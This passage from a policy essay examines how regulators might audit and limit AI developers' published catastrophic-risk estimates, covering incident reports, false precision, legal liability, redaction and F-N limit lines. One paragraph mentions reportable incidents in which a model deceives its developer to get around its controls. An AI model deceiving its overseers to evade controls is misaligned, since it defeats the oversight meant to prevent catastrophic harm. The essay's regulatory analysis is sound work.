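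Auditors can check whether the developer added the frequencies correctly, whether its test results support the first steps of each scenario, and whether it left out a scenario that others include. They can also compare last year's forecast of near misses with what happened. But they can't confirm a frequency of once in 31 million years, and a regulator shouldn't imply that an audited figure has been confirmed. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, which is an argument for letting the regulator choose.

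Even a good auditor lacks some of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know how people use their models, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. They think regulators may have to produce their own estimates. For misuse, a joint estimate would probably be better than one from either side alone, even if the government's part had to stay secret.

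Incident reports will provide a little of the missing evidence. Both state laws require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has died. Such reports could help test the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario, but the states will publish them only in anonymous, combined form. Outsiders won't be able to compare them with any one company's curve unless a reporting rule requires the company to publish its own count.

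### False precision and legal exposure

A figure such as 1 in 61,000 looks like a measurement, so readers may remember it, and ministers may quote it, without the range. One remedy is to round every estimate to a power of ten. Another is to use words, as the EU code permits, which avoids false precision but loses most of the information. One developer may use "unlikely" for 1 in 100 and another for 1 in 10,000, and nobody can add either to a total. Publishing a wide numerical range is more honest, provided the developer displays it as prominently as the central estimate.

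Lawyers will worry that an accident could make a reported frequency look false. California and New York prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company reports a frequency of once in 2,000 years for accidents with 50 or more deaths and one happens in the third year, victims will ask whether the filing was false, since the reported frequency implied only about a 0.15% chance of such an accident within three years.

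Both laws already protect a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances, which is roughly where the line should be. One unlikely accident doesn't prove that an estimate was unreasonable. A company would find it much harder to defend hiding a higher internal estimate or omitting from its filing a scenario that its own staff had warned about.

A filing could also hurt an honest company. By publishing a risk estimate, the company admits that it foresaw the risk, and a court might use that admission against it. The company's lawyers would then prefer vague language or no estimate at all. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Legislators could extend this principle to risk estimates, while leaving the company liable if it failed to act on them.

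Developers may object that publishing a detailed scenario would help attackers. State law already lets developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The table in the sample filing would help an attacker very little, but the risk model behind it might help more, so the model could go to the regulator alone.

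### Publishing a curve and staying below a line

A rule that requires developers only to publish a curve has to settle just the choices above. If it also requires them to stay below a line, it has to specify the line's height and slope, which estimate to compare with the line, and the consequence for crossing it.

If a regulator extended the British line, F = 0.01/N, to the model in the sample filing, every central estimate would be above it, by a factor of 2.5 at 50 deaths and about 320 at a billion. But for the first four death tolls, the low end of the range is below the line and the high end is above it, so whether the model passes would depend on which estimate the regulator used. The whole range is above the line only at a billion deaths, where the estimate has the least evidence behind it.

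The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each type of accident or to all of them together. Koessler and colleagues report that American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other two would have failed the old rule, but it passes the new one. A single limit would let an AI developer accept more risk of misuse in exchange for less risk of loss of control, and the government may not consider these interchangeable.

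Existing and proposed rules contain limits of a kind. Companies that sign the EU code agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin, but they write the acceptance criteria themselves. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill from May, would have the state set minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", but it doesn't specify what level is unreasonable.

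New York may not need another law to start collecting curves. The RAISE Act lets the new state office that oversees it consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. If the office required a table like the one above starting in 2027, it would have at least one round of filings before the proposed deadline for the standards. It could then see which estimates companies were able to support and how often companies disagreed about the same scenario.

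A government that wants a limit sooner could begin by setting one at 50 and 1,000 deaths and using it to trigger a review. If the high end of a developer's range exceeded the limit, the developer would have to explain the main scenario and either reduce the risk or produce evidence for a narrower range. This would reward research that reduces uncertainty, but it would also reward developers that overstate their certainty, so the regulator would need to check the width of the range as carefully as the central estimate.
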